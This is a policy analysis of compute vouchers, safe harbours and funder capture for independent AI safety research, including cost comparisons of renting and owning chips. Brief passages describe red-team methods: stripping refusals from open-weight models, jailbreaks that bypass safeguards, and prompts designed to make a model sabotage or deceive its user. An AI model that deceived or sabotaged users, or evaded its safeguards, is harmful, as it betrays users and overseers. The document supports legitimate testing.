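Suspending a researcher's account partway through a study weakens the study's results. If the owner suspends it after 150 of the 299 runs needed to rule out a 1% rate of sabotage, she can rule out only rates above about 2%. She also loses access for any other work that depends on the account.

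The broker can limit the damage from a closed account by paying for API use after the fact, so that the account doesn't hold any of the issuer's money, and by extending the voucher while the researcher appeals. If all voucher holders use one account in the broker's name, a single disputed experiment could cut off everyone, so each researcher needs a separate account or key that the developer can suspend without affecting the others.

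### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two public commitments to people who test their systems in good faith. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue these testers under the American laws on unauthorised computer access and on bypassing copyright protections. A technical safe harbour would commit the developer to make reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts, offer an independent review of research proposals and an open appeals process, and reinstate accounts penalised by mistake.

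In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users or exposing private data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer would not have sole power to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, a power Meta and Anthropic had under their policies at the time.

Criminals could claim to be researchers, but protection under the legal promise depends on what someone did, and they have to be able to justify it afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would get no protection. The problem is harder to solve for accounts, because a developer has to decide whether to block suspicious prompts before it knows who sent them.

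For this reason, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities, government bodies or non-profits approve researchers in advance. They pointed to the University of Michigan, which had acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data, and proposed trying the idea with AI models at the NAIRR. Each organisation would have its own API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. A voucher broker could do the same job, since it already checks researchers' identities and projects. But developers might approve only a few friendly organisations, and a broker liable for misuse may turn away the riskiest tests.

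Developers have adopted only parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, though the scope remained ambiguous. In June 2024, Klyman and colleagues told American policymakers that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

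In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if someone else does. These promises match the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but they wouldn't by themselves stop a company from closing a researcher's account. It is unclear how many leading AI developers have adopted the safe harbour.

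An issuer could require providers to offer a safe harbour before joining the approved list. It would have to accept losing some providers, however, and if it excluded a major developer, its vouchers could no longer pay for tests of that developer's models. A more modest condition would be a right of appeal to someone outside the developer, who would give a decision with written reasons within, say, ten working days.

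### Access that money can't buy

Even with a safe harbour and unlimited API credit, a researcher gets only the access the developer sells, which is not enough to answer several important safety questions.

| What she can't buy | What she can't find out | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a closed model | Whether its internal activity reveals deception that its answers hide | An open-weight model |
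| An unreleased model | Whether it is dangerous before the public gets it | Testing at the developer's invitation |
| Training data | Whether the model learned a behaviour from examples, or had seen the test answers | A model published with its data |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do if someone got past its refusals | An open-weight model retrained not to refuse |

Safeguards can hide a model's abilities. Suppose a closed model refuses 95 of 100 questions about making a dangerous chemical and answers the other five badly. Its safeguards may be working, but the test doesn't show whether the model could give correct instructions without them. A criminal who later finds a jailbreak could get much better answers. To measure the underlying ability, the researcher needs a version that doesn't refuse, and developers have good reasons not to sell that to the public.

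Longpre and colleagues list other kinds of access that researchers often need, such as the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token and the version of the model from before safety training. Researchers also need the model to stay the same throughout a study. If the owner changes it halfway through, the researcher can't tell whether a new result comes from her experiment or from the update, and nobody else can repeat her work once the old version is replaced or withdrawn.

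The main problem with unreleased models is timing. OpenAI's research credits, for example, work only with public models, so researchers who use them find serious flaws only after customers have started using the product. Some outsiders test models before release, but the developers choose them.

Regulation can open access to models where a voucher can't. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the riskiest models to seek independent external evaluation in most cases. But that requirement doesn't give any particular researcher the right to evaluate a model. A voucher could pay for an approved evaluator's computing, but the developer or the law would still have to set the terms of access.

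### How far open-weight models help

A researcher with an open-weight model can do much of this, including removing the model's refusals, without anyone's permission. Longpre and colleagues found that outside testing in 2024 centred on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could attack on their own machines without risking an account. GPU providers also have usage policies, but if one closes her account, she can move her copy of the model to another.

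Open-weight models still come with licences. The Llama 2 licence ended a user's rights if she used the model's output in certain intellectual property lawsuits, and it let Meta revoke access. Meta couldn't delete copies already downloaded, but a university might stop its staff from using them. Many open-weight developers also withhold the training data, so researchers studying where a behaviour came from need a model like Olmo 3, whose developer publishes much more than the parameters.

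The larger limitation is that a finding about one model may not hold for another. A closed flagship model may be more capable than an open-weight model, may have had different safety training, and usually runs behind filters that the open-weight model lacks.

A researcher can partly bridge this gap by working on both open and closed models. She might first run the interpretability study on an open model, which would cost about $11,100 for 3,700 GPU-hours at $3 each, and use the results to design prompts that make the model deceive its user. Testing those prompts on a closed model would cost about $1,500 more for 299 runs at $5 each, which she can pay only if the voucher covers API access as well as chips. If the closed model also deceives the user, she has found a flaw in a real product. If it refuses, she may not know why, because an outsider often can't tell whether the model declined or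 a separate filter blocked the prompt.

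## How funders and providers can influence the research

A developer can stop a study by refusing to sell access or by closing an account. Funders and providers can also change what researchers study and report without refusing anyone, which is harder to notice. Capture means bending a scheme or its research towards the interests of those who fund, supply or run it. In a voucher scheme, it could come from a provider, donor or issuer, or from researchers who censor themselves to stay funded.

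### Providers that favour friendly users

A provider can disadvantage critics without refusing them access. It can raise a friendly researcher's rate limit within a day and leave a critic waiting a month, or reserve discounts and technical help for people whose work it likes. When chips are scarce, it can also decide whose job runs first.

Developers can distort a whole field by choosing which researchers get free access to their models, even if every paper is honest. Suppose 100 researchers apply to a developer for free access, and 20 of them study problems likely to embarrass the company. If the developer accepts 60 of the other 80 but only 5 of the 20, embarrassing topics fall from 20% of the proposed studies to under 8% of the completed ones. Readers see only those 65 studies and may think the model is safer than it is.

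An outsider could detect favouritism by comparing approval rates, prices and waiting times for critics with those for other researchers who made similar requests. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI models. The available evidence is individual cases, such as the account suspensions that Longpre and colleagues collected, and programmes in which a company picks its own users. The largest of these programmes is OpenAI's plan to give 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free access to its models, starting with 10,000 in summer 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*, participants must come from "select academic institutions". This restriction doesn't show that OpenAI excludes critics. Engadget is concerned that more scientific fields may come to depend on the company's tools, and researchers who depend on free access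 have more to lose by annoying the company.

### Donors that steer topics

A donor can influence research by choosing which questions to fund, because applicants write proposals to fit the call. A change in topics soon after a donor joins could be a sign of this, especially if studies of the donor's own products become rarer. But topics also change when researchers change their minds about what matters, so the timing alone is weak evidence of the donor's influence.

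Companies have a mild and open influence on the topics of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The institute's *Our priority research areas* suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research. The institute also welcomes proposals on problems that its own list leaves out.

OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million. Its announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, argues that developers are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while outside teams can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. Its examples of funded fields include game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. This division of labour may well be efficient, but it would leave the most expensive tests of OpenAI's models mainly to OpenAI. Vouchers for API access would let outsiders do more of those tests.

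### Issuers that want particular results

A ministry that has promised economic growth from AI may find alarming results awkward, while a regulator seeking new powers may welcome them. A philanthropy that exists to prevent AI disasters also has a reason to prefer studies that find danger. Any of these funders could act on its preference when choosing which awards to renew and which to end early.

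The model grant agreement from DSIT, the British ministry that AISI belongs to, provides for monthly reviews and performance reports. It also shortens the notice period for ending a grant without a breach from three months to 30 working days. These terms help to control public spending. There is no sign that DSIT has used them to suppress a finding, but a researcher with awkward early results would know that her funding could end at six weeks' notice.

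Outsiders would need every project's original plan and final report to find out whether an issuer rewards the results it wants. They could then check whether researchers with unwelcome findings were less likely to get another award or took longer to publish. They would also need to allow for the quality of the work, since an issuer has good reason not to renew weak projects.

### Self-censorship before renewal

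Researchers may soften their findings even if nobody asks them to. Suppose a researcher thinks she has a 70% chance of renewing a $50,000 voucher, but only a 40% chance if she publishes a harsh criticism of a company that helps fund the scheme. By her estimate, publishing would cost her $15,000 of expected compute. She will act on that estimate even if the company doesn't care about the criticism.

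There is little evidence of self-censorship, partly because it leaves no rejected proposal or deleted paragraph for an outsider to find. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who avoided topics for fear of losing their accounts. AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two American research institutes, claimed in a submission to the task force designing the NAIRR that academics knew they depended on large technology companies but seldom said so openly. They gave no survey figures to support this claim.

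An issuer could anonymously survey voucher holders about whether they have dropped a topic or changed a conclusion to protect their funding. It could also check whether critical papers tend to appear just after a researcher's last award ends.

### Sponsorship bias in medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of how funding relates to results, because clinical trials usually have declared funders and often test a sponsor's product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined evidence from 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

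| Company-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

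A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored ones would. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that favourable results could be either more or less common in company-sponsored studies.

Poor methods, as reviewers normally measure them, don't explain the gap. Sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment, and were similar to the rest on other standard checks. The gap could arise because companies compare their drugs with weak alternatives or leave failed trials unpublished. Companies might also sponsor trials of products that already look promising, which would produce more favourable results without any bias.

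Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results. But they compared existing studies rather than assigning sponsors at random, so the risk ratios can't distinguish bias from sponsors choosing good products. The mismatch between results and conclusions is harder to explain without bias, because it concerns how researchers described their own data, but that finding rests on only six papers.

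The review also can't show whether governments and charities have biases of their own, since it uses all non-company sponsors as the comparison group.

The closest equivalent in AI safety to a company-funded drug trial is a developer funding a test of its own model, such as an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on credits from OpenAI. A company has less to gain from a particular result when it funds an interpretability study of another developer's open-weight model. A voucher provider also has less control over the research than a drug company that designs the trial and employs some of its authors. The bias in voucher-funded research may therefore be smaller than in medicine, but nobody has measured it.

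### Company funding in AI research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent large study of how much AI research is funded by companies and who cites the funded work. It analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are minimums, because some authors don't declare all their support.

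From 2018 to 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with only public or non-profit funding and 2% of papers with no declared funder. Company-funded papers also cited newer work and were slightly more likely to cite one another.

Gnewuch and colleagues worry that companies may be gaining control over research topics, but their data can't show that company money changed anyone's work. Companies may choose groups that already write influential papers, supply compute that makes better experiments possible, or publicise the papers they pay for. The study doesn't test whether findings favour the funder, and its data end in 2022, when few people were running safety tests on commercial chatbots.

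Financial ties are also common in work closer to safety. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on the ethical and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. This measure is broader than direct funding, because an author may have received the money years earlier or for something else. The finding shows that potential conflicts of interest are common, but doesn't measure how often authors acted on them.

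### Public money for large suppliers

AI Now Institute and Data & Society argued that the government would almost certainly license computing for the NAIRR from the same large companies whose dominance the project was supposed to reduce. They warned that public money would go to those companies and researchers would learn to work with their software, which would make it harder for regulators to challenge them.

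The submission claimed that few researchers can get large amounts of compute and data without going through the big technology companies, citing *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), an essay by AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker. It recommended spending the money instead on scholarships, on research into AI's social effects and on democratic control of the technology. FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech* reported that the two institutes expected the resource to subsidise the companies rather than widen access. Sarah Myers West of AI Now was still sceptical of its aims after the pilot began, according to Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

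Supporters reply that there would be less outside research without the companies. The submission quotes John Etchemendy, a director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, who said that commercial cloud providers spend heavily to stay up to date and that a public supercomputer centre would be obsolete within a few years. The NAIRR pilot supports part of this reply, since companies' yearly in-kind contributions were worth more than twice what NSF had invested in total by mid-2025.

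Events since 2021 have not fully supported either side. AI Now and Data & Society saw no way to build adequate large-scale computing without the big technology companies in the short or medium term. But the NAIRR's federally supported clusters now have more H100-generation chips than the Allen Institute for AI used at once to train Olmo 3, and Britain has built larger public clusters. Older chips have not become obsolete as quickly as Etchemendy feared, since even six-year-old A100s rose in price in 2026. Yet most of the chips in the British clusters come from Nvidia, and several cloud services donated to the NAIRR have gone "on pause".

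A $5 million voucher scheme is too small to entrench Amazon or Microsoft through its spending. It could do more harm by training hundreds of researchers on tools that work with only one company. Approving many small providers would reduce that risk for rented chips but not for closed models, whose owners get paid whoever else is on the list. Refusing to pay those owners would avoid subsidizing them, but outsiders would then run fewer tests of their models, and those tests are the hardest studies to fund in any other way.

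### OpenAI's money in the Alignment Project

OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project helps test whether a company can fund safety research without influencing it. OpenAI says its $7.5 million (£5.6 million) did not create a new selection process or affect the existing one, and only let the fund support more projects that had already been vetted. At the average award of about £450,000, the grant would pay for 12 projects, so without it AISI might have funded 48 instead of 60.

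Some public evidence supports OpenAI's account. According to Business Today, OpenAI announced its grant on 19 February 2026. This was three months after the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had planned to notify applicants. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers but not OpenAI, so most applicants had no reason to write proposals that would please OpenAI, though they did know that Anthropic was involved. Renaissance Philanthropy, another of the fund's backers, helps administer OpenAI's grant, which puts an intermediary between the company and the recipients.

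Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reports OpenAI's contribution and the first 60 awards together, so an outsider can't tell whether AISI had ranked all 60 projects before it knew about OpenAI's money or chose the last dozen afterwards.

The rules also left room for funders to influence which projects were selected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let each funder score full applications by the funder's own criteria, but AISI's guidance doesn't explain how those scores affected the final decisions. AISI doesn't appear to have published which funders used this right or which funder paid for each project. Knowing the date of the final ranking, the funders' scores and the source of each grant would largely settle whether funders influenced selection in this round.

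Seven expert advisers also guide the fund's direction and research focus, according to the UK AI Security Institute. They include academics, the head of Redwood Research and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. A public register of their interests would let applicants check for ties to the backers.

There are too few projects for their results to show much about influence. Suppose AISI had randomly assigned 30 projects to company money and 30 to government money, and company money had the same effect as in the Cochrane review. If half the government-funded projects reached conclusions that favoured developers, about 64% of the company-funded ones would. A standard statistical test would have about a 19% chance of detecting that difference. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 210 projects in each group.

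OpenAI's involvement could have more influence in a later round, because applicants would know from the start that it was paying a fifth of the cost. No such round has taken place, so the two cannot yet be compared.

### Hiding the researcher's identity

A provider can't favour its friends or punish its critics if it doesn't know who is using its compute. The broker could check a researcher's identity itself, open an account under a code name and pay the bills. The provider would still need an emergency contact, which the broker could supply.

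Researchers can keep their work fairly private when they rent chips. The provider sells time on a machine and doesn't need to know what runs on it. A researcher can encrypt her stored files and download an open-weight model from somewhere else. The provider then sees how many chips she uses, for how long, and how much data she moves. A determined provider might be able to read data from a running machine, but most GPU rental firms have little interest in a study of another company's model.

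A researcher who uses an API has to send every prompt to the model's developer, which may also screen it for misuse. A few hundred attempts to provoke sabotage can look like either a safety test or an attack. If she reuses prompts from an earlier paper, the developer may recognise her work. If only three teams in the world study the problem, it may also guess who she is from the topic alone.

Hiding a researcher's name from the developer can also make suspension more likely, because the developer has more reason to block an account if it doesn't know the holder has been vetted. The broker could vouch for the account without naming its holder, and agree to reveal the name if someone suffers real harm. Developers may refuse these terms, particularly for tests that involve weapons or hacking.

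Code names would also let researchers test for favouritism. A researcher could run the same 299 tests from her named account and from an anonymous one, which would cost $2,990 in total at $5 per run. If the model refused far more often on the named account, the developer would need to explain why. The researcher would need to alternate between the accounts so that an update to the model didn't affect only one of them.

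A researcher usually stops being anonymous to the provider when she publishes. For her next project, she would need a new code name and preferably some new prompts.

### Several funders and longer awards

A researcher with several funders depends less on any one of them. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials that companies funded alone, compared with 80% of the 106 that companies funded with others. Extra funders may have made those trials more independent, but companies may also share the cost of trials that are less likely to succeed. Both percentages are probably higher than for ordinary trials, since positive results tend to attract more citations.

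The benefit also depends on how the funders make decisions. Suppose four funders each have an independent 20% chance of objecting to a critical project. If any of them can veto it, the project has only a 41% chance of surviving. If any of them can fund it alone, its chance is 99.8%. An issuer that wants to protect critical work should therefore let funders add projects but not block them.

Having several funders is also less useful if they share an interest. Four competing AI companies may all prefer that nobody publish evidence for strict regulation. In Nvidia's British pledge, the funder also designs the chips, so an independent body would need to choose the projects.

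Longer awards reduce the pressure to please a funder, because a researcher with three years of compute faces one renewal decision instead of three. But a $5 million budget pays for 100 one-year vouchers of $50,000, or only 33 three-year vouchers at the same annual rate. Longer awards also offer little protection if the funder can end them at short notice. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last six to 24 months in general, but only four to six months if AISI funds them directly. A researcher on a six-month award has to start thinking about her next grant almost immediately.

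### Publication rights and disclosure

A voucher should include a written right to publish. The Alignment Project's publication limits depend on the funder and the project, and the UK AI Security Institute advises applicants to clarify any requirements with their funder before releasing results. DSIT's model agreement treats information that either side develops during the funded work as confidential, with some exceptions, so researchers should confirm that they may publish before they sign. Thinking Machines Lab's rule on advance approval is more restrictive.

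An issuer could give funders and providers 30 days to comment on a draft but no power to change or block it. The main exception would be a flaw that criminals could exploit, which the researcher might keep confidential for up to 90 days while the developer fixes it. This rule wouldn't help a researcher who never writes the paper for fear of losing her next award.

Every paper should state who paid for the compute, who supplied it, whether the researcher got a special price and who saw the draft. Free credits are easy to leave out because no money changes hands. Disclosure helps readers and makes studies like the Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues possible, but it doesn't remove bias. Lundh and colleagues found the differences they reported in a field where most trials already declared their funding.

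The issuer should also publish each project's plan at the start, with any dangerous details removed, and later list the projects that never produced a paper. Readers could then see whether unwelcome results were going unpublished.

### Conflict rules for reviewers

Reviewers can favour a funder, a friend or their own line of research. At AISI, a research sponsor helps each shortlisted applicant improve their proposal but doesn't sit on the panel that assesses it. Sponsors can still influence which questions applicants ask.

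ARIA, a British research agency that also backs the Alignment Project, uses only reviewers who have no conflicts of interest and keeps them independent of the programme director. The director makes the final recommendation, so a director's preferences can still outweigh the reviews. A voucher issuer that used this system could require directors to publicly explain any decision to reject a highly rated proposal.

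Applicants for some British public compute review one another's proposals. According to *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, the organisers avoid obvious conflicts when they assign proposals, and they reject the application of anyone who gives consistently poor or unsubstantiated scores. Reviewers can declare a conflict, but only if they feel unable to be objective. People are poor judges of their own objectivity, and the organisers can't easily spot someone who marks a competitor down by one point.

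A voucher issuer could set firmer rules, excluding any reviewer who had published with the applicant in the past three years, worked at the same organisation, or earned money from a developer whose model the project would test. Because the field is small, that might leave only two or three qualified reviewers for some proposals. The issuer could then bring in reviewers from neighbouring fields such as computer security, or let an expert with a conflict of interest answer technical questions without scoring the proposal.

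## Vouchers compared with cash, public clusters and bulk purchase

A funder with $10 million a year for safety researchers' compute could issue vouchers or make cash grants that include a sum for compute. It could also buy a cluster and give away time on it, rent a large block of chips and share it out, or run open-weight models as a free online service. How much research each option supports depends largely on what chips cost to rent and how much of the time researchers keep them busy.

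### When owning a chip beats renting one

An owned chip costs nearly the same whether it is busy or idle. Its cost per useful hour therefore depends on utilisation, the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which someone uses it:

cost per GPU-hour = (yearly depreciation + power + staff) ÷ (8,760 × utilisation)

All three costs are per chip, and depreciation is the purchase price spread over the chip's useful life. Owning costs the same as renting on demand at this level of use:

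break-even utilisation = (yearly depreciation + power + staff) ÷ (8,760 × rental price)

An Indian company's plans give a purchase price for 2026. UrsaCompute committed $300 million to a national network with 2,888 of Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, according to Financial Express' *UrsaCompute commits $300 million to NVIDIA Blackwell infrastructure under IndiaAI Mission*. That comes to about $104,000 per chip. It is best treated as an upper estimate for a B200, because the money pays for more than chips and some of the chips are the newer B300. The rest of the calculation uses these assumptions:

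- the chip lasts five years, so depreciation is $20,800 a year;
- with its share of the server and cooling, it draws two kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $1,750 a year;
- one engineer paid $200,000 looks after 100 chips, or $2,000 per chip.

The total is $24,550 a year, or $2.80 an hour if the chip is never idle. B200s rented for about $5.65 an hour in August, according to Silicon Data's index. If the 29% gap between H100 transaction prices and advertised prices also applied to B200s, a small customer would pay about $7.30. Nebius charged $8.50 in October.

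| Assumptions | Break-even at $5.65 | At $7.30 | At $8.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50% | 38% | 33% |
| Chip lasts three years | 78% | 60% | 52% |
| Chip costs $70,000 | 36% | 28% | 24% |
| One engineer for every 25 chips | 62% | 48% | 41% |
| All three rents fall by 35% | 76% | 59% | 51% |

The result depends heavily on how long a B200 will stay useful, which nobody knows. The formula also leaves out the cost of tying up money. Charging 5% a year on half the purchase price, the average amount tied up over the chip's life, adds $2,600 and raises the first figure from 50% to 55%.

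A busy public cluster can reach these thresholds, but a single researcher's machine often won't. Using a chip 40 hours a week is only 24% utilisation, so the researcher would need to run jobs overnight or share the chip.

### The same $10 million in five designs

Suppose each design spends 5% of its budget on administration, which leaves $9.5 million. Compute bought with vouchers or cash grants costs $7.30 per B200-hour. The reserved block costs $5.65 per GPU-hour for the whole year, whether or not it is used. Cash recipients also pay overhead of 10% on their direct costs. The comparison leaves out storage and downloads, which would add more to the cost of the rental designs.

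| Design | What the money provides | GPU-hours used at 40% utilisation | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vouchers | Chips on demand | 1.30 million | 1.30 million | 1.30 million |
| Cash grants, half spent on compute | Chips on demand, plus $4.3 million for other costs | 0.59 million | 0.59 million | 0.59 million |
| Owned cluster | 387 chips | 1.36 million | 2.37 million | 3.05 million |
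| Reserved block | 192 chips | 0.67 million | 1.18 million | 1.51 million |
| Shared service | 21 large models running all year | Hours are a poor measure | Hours are a poor measure | Hours are a poor measure |

At 70% utilisation, the owned cluster supplies nearly twice as many hours as vouchers. But buying 387 chips costs about $40 million, or four years' budget. If the funder can't borrow and buys what it can afford each year, the cluster starts with 88 chips. At the same utilisation, its yearly supply passes that of vouchers in the third year, and its cumulative supply catches up around the end of the fourth. Any delay in construction pushes both dates back.

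A cluster that size may also be hard to fill. A B200 can do about seven times as much arithmetic per second as an A100, so 387 B200s have roughly ten times the capacity of the CAIS cluster. The operator could admit researchers from other fields to keep the chips busy, but safety researchers would then have to compete with them for computing time.

Like the H100 reservation priced earlier, the reserved block beats vouchers on cost only if researchers use most of it, here at least 77%.

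GPU-hours also don't measure tests of closed models, which researchers run through APIs. Of the five designs, only vouchers and cash can pay for API access. The $9.5 million would cover about 465 evaluations at $20,400 each.

### Stanford's comparison in 2021

When the NAIRR was still a proposal, Ho, King and colleagues at Stanford made a similar calculation in *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021). They compared the cost of Summit, a government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, to the cost of renting the same number of chips from AWS. They estimated Summit's cost over five years at $192 million, including construction, engineering, maintenance and interest. For AWS, they assumed a 10% discount, which one large university had negotiated.

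AWS would have cost 7.5 times as much as Summit if every chip had been in constant use, and the government would have needed an 88% discount to make AWS competitive. AWS would still have cost 2.8 times as much if use had been concentrated in 8.4 hours a day, five days a week.

By those figures, renting a chip from AWS for about eight months cost as much as a chip's share of Summit. At $5.65 an hour, it takes about 25 months of rent to match UrsaCompute's cost of $104,000 per chip. Owning may still be cheaper in 2026, but the advantage looks much smaller.

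Summit's advantage was probably smaller than the headline figure even then. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may omit some non-hardware costs. They report that Oak Ridge's computing facility requested $225 million to operate all its systems in 2021. If a quarter of that went to Summit every year, its five-year cost would rise to about $473 million. AWS would then cost three times as much as Summit under constant use and only slightly more under fluctuating use.

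Comparisons like this can err in either direction. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* estimates what the work done on a university cluster would cost in the cloud. Rental rates overstate that cost because, as the paper explains, a heavy cloud user would negotiate discounts or use interruptible machines. But the estimate leaves out the cluster's staff, power and cooling, and the cloud's data-transfer charges.

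Other estimates collected by Ho and colleagues also favoured owning hardware over renting it, by widely varying amounts. Renting from any of three cloud companies would have cost 2.7 to 5.5 times as much as Purdue University's cluster over five years. Virginia Tech estimated the cost of its own cluster at $15.5 million and of the same work on AWS at $136.3 million. Compute Canada, which ran shared clusters for Canadian academics, concluded in 2016 that commercial clouds cost four to ten times as much as its own machines, and 40 times as much for storage. Compute Canada had an interest in this result because it was assessing its own operation. One reason for the gap was that it could accept less reliable service than commercial customers pay for.

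Despite these results, Ho and colleagues recommended expanding cloud credits through CloudBank, which the government could do quickly, while testing a public cluster. A cluster would take about two years to build after a contractor was chosen, and they weren't sure that public software would be as easy to use as the commercial clouds'. Stanford had lobbied for the law that set up the NAIRR task force, and its AI institute received money or cloud credits from several large technology companies, so it had ties to both the public and commercial options.

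### What vouchers and cash do best

Vouchers can start quickly because the chips already exist. The NIH pilot planned to deliver credits about eight weeks after a round opened, while a new cluster takes years. A researcher can also pick a different chip or provider for each project. If a better chip appears next year, she can rent it at once, but a cluster's owner must keep using the old chips or sell them at a loss.

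Voucher holders pay a high hourly price for that freedom. In the comparison above, they pay $7.30 for an hour that costs $4.00 on a cluster running at 70% utilisation. The higher price may still be good value for a three-week study, but probably not for a laboratory that needs the same eight chips every day for three years.

Cash is more useful than a voucher when chips aren't what limits the research. Suppose a team has $50,000 and slow training code. A voucher would cover only GPU time, but with cash the team could pay an engineer $20,000 to tune the code and rent chips with the remaining $30,000. If the engineer matched the average 4.3-fold speed-up that Khandelwal and colleagues achieved on small models, that $30,000 would buy as much training as $129,000 would with the original code. Cash could also pay for a second-hand server or for someone to check results that AI agents produced.

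A funder that gives cash instead of vouchers gives up some control over how the money is spent. The grant agreement can limit what a team buys with its compute budget, but stricter limits make the grant more like a voucher.

Applying for a grant also takes time that doesn't appear in any budget. Allen and Taufer report that the share of proposals that NSF funded fell from 26% to 19% in fiscal 2025. They point out that overhead payments don't compensate universities for preparing proposals that fail. If a proposal takes 40 hours to write and 19% succeed, researchers spend about 210 hours writing for every award. A voucher scheme reduces this time only if it has a shorter form or a higher success rate.

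### Owned chips and the case against renting

In its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, which closed on 31 October 2026, the Foresight Institute argues that independent researchers should own their compute. It says that renting can expose research data, that prices are rising, and that cloud companies or governments could decide to use the chips for something else. It also claims that five companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute.

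Foresight asked for small clusters that people can set up without expert help, along with software, pilot installations and a business model for selling them widely. Its grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. Even $100,000 wouldn't quite buy one B200 at UrsaCompute's price, so most projects would have to use older or cheaper chips. They could run small models and many fine-tuning experiments, but not the largest open-weight models at full size.

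Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and private local compute at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and strongly favours people who will work there in person. A researcher in Nairobi could use a voucher from home but would probably have to travel to benefit from a hub.

The price argument for buying chips rather than renting them looked stronger in the summer of 2026 than at the end of the year. Owners avoid rent increases but take on the risk that rents will fall. Those who bought in January avoided the increase that followed, but anyone who bought just before long leases became cheaper was left with expensive hardware.

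Security is a better reason to own hardware. A researcher who has removed a model's safeguards, or found a serious unfixed flaw, may not want to leave her files on someone else's machine. If she owns the machine, no provider can read her data, suspend her account or give her place to a larger customer. But she then has to install updates, control who can enter the room and detect intruders, which a good data centre does more reliably than most small teams. A non-profit cluster with professional staff could offer both privacy and protection.

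Foresight suggests that owners could cover part of the cost by selling idle compute through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. If a researcher uses a B200 for 24% of the year and sells another 40% at $3 an hour, her net cost falls from $11.68 to $6.68 per hour of her own use, slightly below the $7.30 rental price. But her machine would then process strangers' requests, which weakens the security that justified buying it. She could keep sensitive files on a separate computer, or sell time only between confidential projects.

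Owned clusters also let a public body offer small amounts of computing time without an elaborate competition. According to Ho and colleagues, Compute Canada gave every eligible professor low-priority access, which most found sufficient. About 15% of principal investigators received more through scientific and technical review. This arrangement spares most researchers from writing a proposal, but they may wait in a long queue. Demand from Compute Canada's roughly 16,000 users far exceeded capacity.

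### Bulk purchase and National Compute

Anjney Midha, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, founded Amp to buy computing power from data centres and share it among start-ups, universities and other organisations. The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI 'grid'* (2026) reports that Amp had raised more than $1.3 billion. Liam Fedus, whose start-up Periodic Labs agreed to join the pool, said that pooling demand allows "far more serious conversation about buying computing power".

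A broker could pool safety researchers' orders into a bulk purchase, but a fixed block of compute is hard to match to irregular demand. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) notes that scientific work is sporadic and depends on temporary funding, while standard cloud discounts reward long, continuous use.

National Compute, another company Midha co-founded, tries to pool computing on a national scale. In October 2026 it planned to donate $100 million in compute credits to the Genesis Mission, an American government programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research, according to Antena 3, a Romanian news channel citing Politico. National Compute combines capacity from several providers, and its backers include the cloud companies Vultr and Crusoe. Users can buy time as they need it, reserve capacity for larger projects or connect their own machines. The company aims to assemble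 two gigawatts of computing by 2030 and had so far allocated 750 megawatts.

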